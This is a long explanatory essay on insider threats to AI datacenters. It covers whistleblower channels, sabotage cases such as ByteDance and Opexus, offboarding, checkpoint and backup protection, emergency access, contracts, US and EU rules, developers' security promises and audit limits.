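Someone preparing to report a danger may behave much like a thief. Both may search for documents outside their usual work, copy them and contact outsiders. Monitoring software can't determine their motive, and a company may be tempted to treat an embarrassing disclosure as a security breach.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating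 with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Judging between these accounts would require knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions allowed. The dispute can discourage other employees from speaking up whichever account is correct, because they can't tell which is right. Written rules that name the outside evaluators, the permitted topics and the person who approves exceptions would make such conflicts less likely and real violations easier to prove.

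Protected reporting channels are the main response to concerns about silencing people. US trade-secret law gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, bars retaliation against certain employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. Its protections cover employees who work on managing the gravest risks, so a vendor's rack technician would probably have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

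An anonymous reporting channel doesn't protect staff if the security team can look up who used it. The company can have an outside firm run the channel and exclude its traffic from the monitoring logs. A thief could use that exemption to send out stolen data, but a size limit of a few megabytes would block model weights while letting written complaints through. A short technical secret would still fit within the limit, so the company has to accept some risk of leaks in return for hearing about dangers.

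The company can also limit who sees the monitoring data. Analysts could see ID numbers instead of names until a security officer and a lawyer both agree to reveal an identity, which applies dual authorization to the monitoring. Every search of a person's records should be logged, and someone outside the security team should review those entries, because the analysts are insiders too and know where the cameras don't reach.

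## Protecting availability from sabotage and mistaken destruction

Monitoring can identify a saboteur afterward, but it can't restore a deleted checkpoint. To protect availability from both sabotage and honest mistakes, an operator has to limit how much one person can destroy and keep enough intact to recover.

### Ways to stop an AI datacenter

| What the insider does | What it can stop | What limits the damage |
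|---|---|---|
| Damages servers, cables or coolant hoses | Usually one rack or a few | Two-person presence, leak sensors, spare servers |
| Shuts off power or cooling | A data hall or a whole building | Few badges for plant rooms, duplicate equipment in separate rooms |
| Deletes data or checkpoints | A training run, perhaps permanently | Dual authorization, delayed deletion, copies under other administrators |
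| Deletes encryption keys | Everything those keys protect | A waiting period, a split backup of each key |
| Tampers with training jobs | One job, or weeks of results | A second person's review of code changes, old checkpoints |

Staff quickly notice a cut hose or a hall that has lost power. Software tampering can go unnoticed for much longer because it resembles ordinary faults. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip gets a calculation wrong without reporting an error. If a colleague alters the code so that a training run keeps going wrong, engineers may spend weeks looking for such a chip.

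### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern had disrupted the training of one of its AI models. The company later sued Tian Keyu, a master's student at Peking University who had worked in its commercial products and technology department. Xu (2024), in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*, reported the company's allegation that the intern tampered with code between June and July, reportedly because he was frustrated with how the company allocated resources. He apparently didn't need to steal a password or break in, since the training jobs belonged to his own team.

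Online rumors put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs and millions of dollars. ByteDance called this exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). The company also said the incident did not affect the project or its businesses, but it did not disclose the actual loss, according to Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*.

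The only public figure for the loss comes from ByteDance's lawsuit, which sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. A Beijing court accepted the case on November 25, 2024. Insurance Journal (2024) said it was unusual in China to sue an intern for such a large sum. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, $1.1 million would pay for 8,000 of them for just under two days. That is modest for two months of alleged interference, although the damages claimed may not match the actual loss.

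A company insider quoted in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance* (Xu, 2024) said Tian had denied the accusation many times, blamed another intern and reported the alleged defamation to the police. No judgment appears to have been published, so the accusation remains unproven.

Requiring a second engineer to approve every change to shared training code would make this kind of tampering harder. It would also help establish who did it. If several interns can run code under one account, investigators can't tell from the logs which of them made a change, and an innocent person may have no way to prove their innocence.

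### Ninety-six databases in an hour

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers, worked for Opexus, a Washington company that supplies software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosts data for some of them. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015 and gone to prison. When Opexus discovered Sohaib's conviction, it fired both during an online meeting on February 18, 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*.

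The superseding indictment from the U.S. Department of Justice gives a timeline for that afternoon:

- At about 4:50 p.m., the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection.
- At 4:55, Sohaib tried to log in and failed. Muneeb got in and told his brother that he was still connected.
- At 4:56, Muneeb locked other users out of an agency's database and then deleted it.
- At 4:58, he deleted a database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security.
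- At 4:59, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.
- By 5:52, he had deleted about 96 databases.
- Between 6:22 and 6:28, he copied about 1,805 files from his company laptop to a USB drive.

That averages one database every 35 seconds. The Justice Department's press release says the deletions took several hours, but the indictment gives more precise timing. By either account, Muneeb had far more time than he needed to delete the databases.

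He pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud in April 2026. The US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026. A jury convicted Sohaib in May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm.

Several agencies temporarily lost the systems they use to answer public records requests. Almost a year after the deletions, the chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026), which oversees health, education and labor policy, was still asking Opexus whether it had recovered the databases. The indictment gives no recovery cost beyond the legal threshold of $5,000 in losses.

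Sudhish Ramesh resigned from the network equipment maker Cisco in April 2018. That September, he got into its cloud systems and deleted 456 virtual machines that ran its WebEx Teams service. More than 16,000 accounts stopped working for up to two weeks. US prosecutors said Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers.

### Cutting off access at dismissal

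Opexus says both brothers underwent background checks before it hired them, but the checks missed their convictions. The company dismissed them after discovering the convictions, but leaving one account active undid the benefit of the dismissal.

NIST's control for departing staff, PS-4, lets each organization set its own deadline for disabling accounts. It also suggests disabling them before telling someone about a dismissal. For a storage administrator in an AI datacenter, the deadline should be zero minutes. A strict procedure would go like this:

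1. Before the meeting, security staff list every account, badge, access key and shared password the person has.
2. When the meeting starts, one command disables them all and ends any open sessions, because a person who has already logged in may otherwise stay connected.
3. A second employee checks that the accounts no longer work and calls the manager.
4. Only then does the manager announce the dismissal.
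5. Administrators replace shared passwords and search automated scripts for access keys that the person created.

Step 3 might have saved the databases, since testing both brothers' accounts would have shown that Muneeb's still worked. Step 5 matters more for people who leave on good terms, like Ramesh, because nobody feels any urgency and overlooked access can last for months.

Resignations are harder to handle because the employee chooses when to give notice. Someone planning sabotage can carry it out first, so the remaining controls have to work against people who still have valid access.

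### What an hour's outage costs

An accelerator's rental price is a convenient measure of what an hour of its work is worth. Prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract, but at an illustrative $3 an hour, an outage of 100,000 accelerators would cost $300,000 an hour. The hourly loss would be $200,000 at $2 and $500,000 at $5. These sums exclude repairs and lost customers.

A training job also loses the work it has done since its last checkpoint, plus the time it needs to restart. If the outage begins at a random moment, the job loses half the interval between checkpoints on average and the whole interval at worst. With a ten-minute restart, a one-hour outage costs:

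| Time between checkpoints | Average cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $375,000 | $400,000 |
| 30 minutes | $425,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 hours | $800,000 | $1.25 million |
| 24 hours | $3.95 million | $7.55 million |

Saving a checkpoint takes time too, so more frequent is not always better. In 1974, John Young published an approximation for the best interval:

*interval* = √(2 × *time to save* × *average time between failures*)

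Meta estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one failure every 18 minutes (1,080 seconds). If each checkpoint pauses training for 10 seconds, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 10 × 1,080) seconds, or about two and a half minutes. Ordinary hardware faults are therefore reason enough to save checkpoints so often that one act of sabotage would lose fairly little training progress.

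Storage systems may be too slow to save a full checkpoint every few minutes. Companies can keep the most frequent checkpoints in other servers' memory, which is faster, but a power cut erases them all at once, and the job then has to resume from an older copy in storage. Newer recovery methods have a similar limit. Guo and Tomlinson describe one in which the surviving servers redo only the part of a calculation that a failed server lost, which doesn't help if the whole hall loses power.

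Frequent checkpoints limit the loss only if at least one good checkpoint survives. If an insider deletes every copy 60 days into a training run, the company loses computing worth $432 million at the same price. Slow tampering can also leave a company without a good checkpoint. If engineers discover that somebody altered the training code six weeks ago, they may have to return to a checkpoint from before the change, and a company that keeps only the last few won't have one.

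### Making deletion slow and difficult

NIST's control CP-9(7) requires two people to authorize the deletion or destruction of any backup information the organization designates. Both people need enough expertise to judge whether the deletion follows the organization's policy. The control is optional even for high-impact federal systems, because none of NIST's standard baselines includes it.

Requiring approval for every routine deletion would lead to rubber-stamping, so it makes more sense for software to delete old checkpoints on a fixed schedule and for two people to approve any change to that schedule. The company might keep every checkpoint for a day, then one a day for a month and one a week after that.

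An insider can still destroy checkpoints without asking to delete one:

- Overwriting a file with random data has the same effect as deleting it.
- Changing the system's clock may make recent copies look old enough to delete.
- Deleting an encryption key makes every copy encrypted with it useless.
- Saving damaged checkpoints for long enough lets the schedule itself remove the last good ones.

The system therefore also has to require two approvals for these actions, where it can recognize them. To guard against damaged checkpoints, software can load each new one on a few servers and test the model before deleting an older copy.

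Under **delayed deletion**, a delete command only hides the file, and the system erases it after a set period, such as 14 days. The system notifies several people, and any one of them can cancel the deletion. If Opexus had used a delay that Muneeb couldn't override, it could have restored the databases the same evening.

Delaying deletion takes storage. A model with two trillion parameters needs about 28 terabytes per full checkpoint, at 14 bytes per parameter for the weights and training state. Keeping seven checkpoints a day for 14 days takes 2.7 petabytes, while keeping one a day takes less than 0.4. An operator can apply the delay to one checkpoint a day and delete the others immediately.

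Some storage systems can block anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. In the strict mode of Amazon's Object Lock, even the account's most powerful user cannot shorten that period. This protects files from a corrupt administrator without an approval process. It doesn't protect against someone destroying the drives, so at least one locked copy should be in another building.

Different people should run the training cluster and the backup system, and neither group should have accounts on the other's system. It is also safer for the backup system to collect files from the cluster through a read-only account than for the cluster to send them. To send files, the cluster needs an account on the backup system, which a saboteur may be able to use to delete backups. The read-only account can still read the weights, so it needs protection against theft as strong as the cluster's own.

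Backups also fail by accident. In December 2021, a faulty update to a backup script deleted about 77 terabytes of files from Kyoto University's supercomputer storage. The script came from the system's supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Fourteen research groups lost files, and four could not restore theirs from backup. An approver who saw only a request to update the backup software would probably have agreed to it. Updating the copies one at a time, a few days apart, would have been a better safeguard. Regular test restores would show whether the backups work.

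### Power and cooling rooms

Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the systems that manage power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate effort. So for now, an operator who wants NIST's advice on sabotage of the power systems must use its general catalogue.

In May 2017, an accidental power failure at a British Airways datacenter near Heathrow Airport disrupted the journeys of about 75,000 passengers. Willie Walsh, chief executive of the airline's parent company, said an engineer had disconnected the power and that a surge did the damage when it came back on. The engineer had permission to be in the building but not to disconnect the power. Walsh estimated the cost at about £80 million.

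A badge for the data hall should therefore not open the rooms with switchboards, batteries, pumps and generators, and few electricians need to enter the hall. For planned work on live equipment, one person can read each step aloud from a written plan while another carries it out. This is slower, but switching operations happen far less often than server repairs.

Duplicate equipment helps only if one person can't reach both sets. If two power lines pass through the same room, someone in that room can cut both. Control software creates the same risk, since an engineer with remote access to every pump can stop them all without entering any room. Limiting each account to one half of the cooling system makes this harder, as does a manual override at the pumps that still works if the software fails.

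Emergency power-off buttons let anyone cut the power during a fire or an electrical accident, but that access also makes them easier to misuse. NIST's control PE-10 calls for a shutoff that is accessible to authorized staff and protected from unauthorized use. A hinged cover with an alarm, in view of a camera, is a reasonable compromise because it takes only a second to lift, whereas a lock could cause a fatal delay.

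Spare servers reduce the effect of damage at the racks. If a site keeps 2 percent of its 100,000 accelerators in reserve, the spares are worth $6,000 an hour at the same rental price, or about $53 million a year. Ordinary faults can be frequent enough to justify that expense, and the site can run interruptible jobs on the spares. Spare servers don't help when a whole hall loses cooling. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace, so a spare transformer may be worth more than another row of servers.

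### Where confidentiality and availability pull apart

A rough calculation can help a company decide how many copies of a checkpoint to keep. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of theft and a 5 percent chance of accidental loss in a year, all independent. Suppose also a 0.5 percent chance that an administrator with access to all the copies deletes them.

| Copies | Chance that someone steals at least one | Chance of losing all, separate administrators | Chance of losing all, one shared administrator |
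|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 4.9% | Less than 0.0001% | 0.50% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values. The second copy removes most of the risk of accidental loss, and each later copy increases the risk of theft by more than it reduces the risk of loss. With a shared administrator, no number of copies reduces the risk below 0.5 percent. Two or three copies under separate administrators are therefore better than five under one. For simplicity, the separate-administrator column leaves out the chance that several administrators conspire.

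Encryption reduces the danger from extra copies, but the company then has to protect the keys from both theft and deletion. Splitting a backup of each key among several people helps with both. A waiting period before a key is permanently deleted, such as the 7 to 30 days that Amazon's key management service requires, helps only against deletion.

Such a delay in destroying keys conflicts with the advice to destroy a failed drive's key before anyone removes the drive, because a drive stolen during that week or more would still be readable. An operator can resolve this by giving drives and checkpoints separate keys. It can then destroy a failed drive's key immediately, since the storage system can rebuild the lost data from other drives, but it has to wait before destroying the key to a backup.

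Strict destruction procedures can also eliminate the last good copy of data. If a storage system wrongly marks several healthy drives as failed, technicians who follow the procedure correctly may destroy data that exists nowhere else, even though each drive is replaceable on its own. Before the system deletes a drive's key, it should confirm that it has rebuilt the data elsewhere. It should also require a second approval to retire more than a few drives at once. Drives awaiting that approval can stay in a locked rack, still encrypted and under two-person control.

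Saboteurs could also exploit automatic defenses. Google's system wipes servers and disconnects racks when it detects tampering, so an insider could cause an outage by triggering such a system on one rack after another. An operator could limit how many racks the software may isolate per hour without human approval, though a saboteur with accomplices might then use the limit to protect a theft.

### When waiting for a second person is dangerous

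A technician who finds a coolant leak at three in the morning may have to wait ten minutes for the only other person with the right badge. If the leak has stopped the whole training job, that wait costs $50,000 in computing time at the same rental price. That loss is tolerable, but if coolant reaches live electrical equipment, it endangers people, and NIST's warning about waiting for a second approval applies.

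Strong security can also slow recovery from accidents. On October 4, 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's datacenters from the internet for about six hours. Software that should have blocked the command had a bug. Engineers had to go to the datacenters in person, where physical security and hardware designed to resist modification delayed them further. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, wrote afterward that he still considered the everyday protection worth a slower recovery from rare outages.

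That judgment seems right for an AI company too, if it separates actions by how easily they can be reversed. Closing a valve, pausing a job or cutting power to one rack may cost money, but the company can recover. Deleting a checkpoint or releasing a copy of the weights is permanent. So one person can have the power to stop things in an emergency, but two people must approve anything irreversible. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a mechanism for final human approval of critical actions, and their main example is the release of an unapproved model. Such a release can almost always wait for a second opinion, unlike closing a valve to stop a leak.

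### Emergency access and review afterward

Companies call a procedure for bypassing normal approvals "break-glass" access, after the glass over a fire alarm. For an administrator who can't reach an approver, it could work like this:

1. The administrator opens a sealed envelope or safe that contains the login for an emergency account. Opening it sets off an alarm.
2. The administrator types a reason, and the system immediately notifies the security team and at least one senior manager.
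3. The account can shut down equipment, restart services and pause jobs. It cannot read weights, delete backups or change the logs.
4. The access expires after an hour unless a second person extends it.
5. By the next working day, someone from outside the team compares the commands and camera footage with the stated reason.
6. Staff replace the password and seal the envelope again.

The emergency account must not depend on the systems it is meant to repair. If its password is stored in an online vault and the network is down, nobody can retrieve the password. A paper copy in a safe works even during a power cut. The operator should test the procedure at least twice a year, with a different person each time.

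A dishonest administrator can invent or cause an emergency to get this access. The limits in step 3 are the main protection, because they block access to the weights even when the pretext is convincing. The review makes repeated abuse risky. A manager should also count how often people use the procedure. Two uses a year suggest real emergencies, but if staff use it twice a week, the normal approval system is probably too slow and they are working around it.

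A thief could pull a fire alarm and walk out with a drive in the crowd, because doors have to open from the inside during an evacuation and guards can't make people line up for a search while a building burns. Guards can lead everyone to a fenced assembly area and search them there once they are safe. Before the hall reopens, software can compare the drives in every server with the last record from before the alarm, so investigators know within minutes whether any are missing.

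## Who requires these controls and how compliance is checked

Insider-threat controls cost money and slow people down, so their use depends on who can insist on them. At many AI datacenters, an AI company owns the weights, a cloud provider owns the servers, and a separate landlord owns the building. At Stargate's site in Abilene, for example, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle runs the servers, and OpenAI uses them.

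### Who employs the guard and owns the drive

Contracts vary, but the usual division looks like this:

| | AI company's own site | Cloud provider's own site | Cloud provider in a landlord's building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs or hires the guards | AI company | Cloud provider | Landlord, sometimes with the provider's own guards at its hall |
| Who owns the drives | AI company | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
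| Who destroys the drives | AI company or its contractor | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, often through a contractor |
| Who may inspect | AI company | Cloud provider and the auditors it hires | Provider in its own hall; elsewhere, whatever the lease allows |

In the arrangements in the last two columns, the company with the most to lose from a theft has the least control over the building. Amazon, for instance, normally gives cloud customers auditors' reports instead of letting them tour its datacenters. An AI company that spends billions of dollars with one provider can negotiate for more, such as its own inspectors or a separate hall, but a small company can't.

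Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared datacenters. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to protect the site from malicious code its tenants might run. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the NIST draft treats security as a shared responsibility but puts more emphasis on the operator's obligations. This emphasis makes sense for guards and drives because the operator is often the only one of the three with staff in the data hall.

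### A drive that falls between contracts

Suppose an AI company rents servers that a cloud provider keeps in a landlord's building. Each party has agreed to something sensible:

- The provider has promised the AI company that it will sanitize every retired drive.
- The landlord's guards have to stop any equipment that leaves without a gate pass.
- The drive's manufacturer replaces failed drives under warranty if the provider returns them.
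- A repair firm has promised the manufacturer that it will collect failed drives within two days.

Suppose a drive that may contain readable weights fails. The repair firm's technician removes it, the provider's shift manager signs a pass, and the guard compares the serial numbers and lets the technician leave with the drive. Everyone has kept to their contract. The provider counts a warranty return as a repair, so the drive never appears on its list of retired equipment, and an auditor who checks that list will find nothing wrong.

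The AI company can prevent this by forbidding any drive that has held its data from leaving the site intact. Its contract should make one party responsible for each drive from installation to destruction, and require the provider to include the same rule in its own contracts with the landlord, manufacturer and repair firm. Encryption with a key that the AI company controls is a useful safeguard in case one of these parties ignores the rule.

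### What is binding in December 2026

No general law in the United States or the European Union requires AI companies to use two-person rules, search people at the exit or shred drives. The laws that come closest either leave the choice of controls to the company or apply only to government contractors.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US rules for contractors with security clearances | Companies that handle classified information | A formal insider-threat program |
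| Section 1513 of the US defense act for 2026 | The Pentagon now; its AI contractors after it changes its contract rules | A security framework that covers insider risk |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the biggest models | A published framework, which the company must follow |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | An adequate level of protection |
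| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | A security goal that covers insiders |

The rules for cleared contractors are the strictest in the table, but they protect a model only on classified systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight companies to use their AI on its classified networks. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, and the same weights may also be on servers in ordinary commercial datacenters, where those rules don't apply.

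### The US defense acts for 2026 and 2027

The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1513, its main provision on AI security, orders the secretary of defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires. The framework has to cover the risks that the department's workforce faces or creates, and it names insider threats among them. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the provision in its entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

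Read literally, that clause is about the Pentagon's own staff and does not mention technicians who work for an AI company. The department could still include contractors' employees, because the framework must also cover theft and tampering and the section's list of topics is not exhaustive. Leaving them out would be odd, but the act lets the department decide.

The act also requires the department to make contractors follow the framework, by changing its procurement rules or taking similar action. This would bind any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under an agreement with the department, which could easily include a cloud provider. A landlord with no contract with the department would be bound only if its tenant passed the requirements down in the lease.

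For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers. But the secretary must also weigh the security benefits against how much the requirements would slow AI development. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* adds that the framework is meant to become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's program for checking its contractors' security.

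Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The only deadline was for a progress report to Congress, due within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. Until the department changes its contract rules, the section imposes no duty on AI companies.

Two other sections are less demanding. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) summarizes a requirement for a Pentagon-wide policy on AI security within 180 days and a report on threats by August 31, 2026. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), an analysis by an AI safety organization, argues that the policy and framework could help the Pentagon prepare for insiders as well as outsiders. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) reproduces an order to the NSA to publish guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The order doesn't mention insiders,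 although hostile states often recruit them. Companies don't have to follow the guidance.

The act for 2027 was not yet law when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. In the House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) had proposed that the Pentagon issue guidance for its AI contractors on vetting, access controls, monitoring and espionage. The guidance would be voluntary, and under a separate clause nothing in it should be "construed to require" a contractor to adopt any safeguard.

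U.S. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed stronger requirements in October 2026 in the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent reports that it would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights, certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate, and report any theft of weights within 72 hours of discovery. Another Senate bill, S. 4656, covers foreign attempts to get at AI systems "through insider threats" and compromised personnel. Both bills were still proposals.

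A 72-hour deadline would make companies report faster, but it starts only when they discover the theft. Google took 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads. Rules that depend on Pentagon contracts apply only to companies that sell to the Pentagon. The May 2026 agreements excluded Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

### California's SB 53 and the European rules

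California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", which includes insiders.

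SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. A company could publish a framework with weak controls against insiders and comply by following it. If the company breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Renting 100,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each costs about that much for three hours and 20 minutes.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so this rule may not require a company to report that a spy has copied its best model.

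The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act's preamble mentions physical access controls as one way to do this. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

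The act doesn't define an adequate level of protection. The July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies one way to show that their protection is adequate. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including "insider threats". The code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights, and for training staff to recognize insider threats. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

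Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. Companies can refuse, as Meta did, but the act still binds them and they must show compliance another way. The code's reporting rule is stricter than SB 53's because signatories must tell the EU's AI Office about a serious security breach, such as a theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### Standards that companies may choose to follow

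The standards written specifically for AI datacenters are all voluntary, and most are unfinished. Guo and Tomlinson published their draft, NIST SP 800-239, on July 27, 2026, and NIST took comments until September 25. No final version appears to have followed. The draft briefly discusses insiders as a critical risk, but leaves personnel and the building to separate work. It also acknowledges that AI datacenter security lacks established standards and best practices.

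Voluntary NIST documents often become mandatory. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* gives the example of SP 800-53, which federal contracts and the government's cloud program now require. A datacenter operator that wants federal customers has good reason to read the draft now.

The separate work may already have begun. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on July 22 and 23 lists a talk on an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" by Tomlinson of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that deals with advanced AI. The same session included a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre on a "RAND SL3 Standard". SL3 is the first of RAND's levels to cover attacks by insiders, so a detailed standard for it would probably be more useful to most companies today than one for SL5. Neither the framework nor the SL3 standard is binding.

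The SL5 draft is at version 0.1, from March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The SL5 Task Force has since updated its vetting rules and, at the NIST workshop, presented AI705, an overlay that adapts the US rules for secure rooms to AI datacenters.

The draft's acknowledgments list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement. Their involvement makes the draft more practical, but it also means that people from the companies that would have to follow the standard are helping to shape it.

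### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

The three leading American developers each have a published safety policy that includes security. The policies differ most in which insiders they leave out.

| Company and policy | Promise on security | Insiders outside the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Protection against most non-state attackers and "basic" insiders | Sophisticated insiders and those working for a state |
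| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Limited access, monitoring and outside audits for highly capable models | None named |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A RAND level for each dangerous capability | All insiders at SL2; some at higher levels |

Anthropic's security promise excludes sophisticated insiders, whom it defines by access instead of skill as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. The promise therefore doesn't cover theft by a storage administrator who could copy the weights, but it does cover theft by a salesperson without such access. Anthropic added this exclusion shortly before it activated the standard for Claude Opus 4. It rewrote the entire policy in February 2026 and now relies more on published plans and risk reports.

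Google DeepMind recommends RAND's SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so Google could follow its recommendation for a model that helps with biological weapons and still have no plan to stop a dishonest employee. In practice Google does much more, including using metal detectors at the exit and software that detects tampering, but it could drop those measures without breaking the policy.

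Anthropic's promise is narrower than OpenAI's but precise enough for critics to test. OpenAI's sounds stronger because its framework doesn't name a group of insiders that it excludes. However, OpenAI never specifies which attackers it can stop, so it is hard to show that the company has fallen short.

### Does Anthropic meet its own standard?

Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams in its May 2025 security standard. Critics have argued since that year that it does not provide this protection. Anthropic runs its models on servers that belong to Amazon, Google and other cloud providers, some of which sell competing models. Those providers' technicians can reach the machines, and their executives can send people to them. The critics conclude that a team from one of these providers could take the model weights.

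Defenders reply that standing next to a server doesn't give anyone access to its data. Their main example is the Nitro System, the hardware and software that run Amazon's cloud servers. Amazon says nobody at the company, however senior, has an account or tool that can read a customer's data on these servers, and that no policy change could remove this protection because it is built into the hardware. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine these claims.

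Critics answer that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it, and that a moderately skilled team could do the same to a server while it is running a model. They also cite Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference, which describes protections a datacenter would need against physical attacks. They take this as a sign that today's datacenters lack some of those protections.

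Recent research supports the critics on this point. In October 2025, academics demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that intercepts traffic between a server's processor and its memory. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted secrets from the confidential-computing features of Intel and AMD processors. The attack doesn't transfer directly to Nitro because Nitro has a different design. But NCC Group's review was about logins and administrative tools, which attackers don't need if they can attach probes to the circuit board.

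The defenders' reply is convincing when the attacker is a single technician on an ordinary shift, who has no login and would need hours alone with an open server. It is much weaker when the attacker is the cloud provider itself, which can move a server to its own laboratory and which writes and signs the firmware that keeps its staff out. No evidence suggests that any provider has carried out such an attack. Amazon and Google are unlikely to try, because they are large investors in Anthropic and would risk their cloud businesses if customers found out. But Anthropic's standard concerns whether an attempt would succeed.

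Whether Anthropic complies also depends on how one classifies the provider's staff. The promise excludes insiders who can get access to systems that process weights, so if the staff count as insiders, Anthropic complies almost by definition. If they count as a rival's espionage team, the promise covers them and the critics are probably right. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by saying in its policy which employees and executives of cloud providers it expects to stop.

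### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits check

Since most customers can't inspect a datacenter themselves, they rely on audits. The two most common are SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm compares a company's controls with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, which makes it much more useful for assessing protection against insiders. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might pick 25 people who left during the year and check when the company canceled their badges.

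ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its latest edition lists 93 controls, including staff screening, secure areas and disposal of equipment. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between full audits.

Both systems let the company choose what the audit covers. A certificate may apply to the head office and an older cloud service but not to the datacenter that opened last month. A SOC 2 report can also "carve out" suppliers, so the auditor assumes, for example, that the landlord's guards do their job and does not test them. A control that no contract covers is then missed by the audit too. Customers should therefore read the report's scope and list of assumptions first.

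Sampling also limits what an auditor can find. Suppose 12 of a site's 1,250 failed drives disappeared during the year, and the auditor checks 25 of the 1,250 at random. The sample has only about a 22 percent chance of including a missing drive. If the auditor picks the 25 from the destruction certificates instead of the servers' own records, the sample can't include a missing drive, because the missing drives have no certificates.

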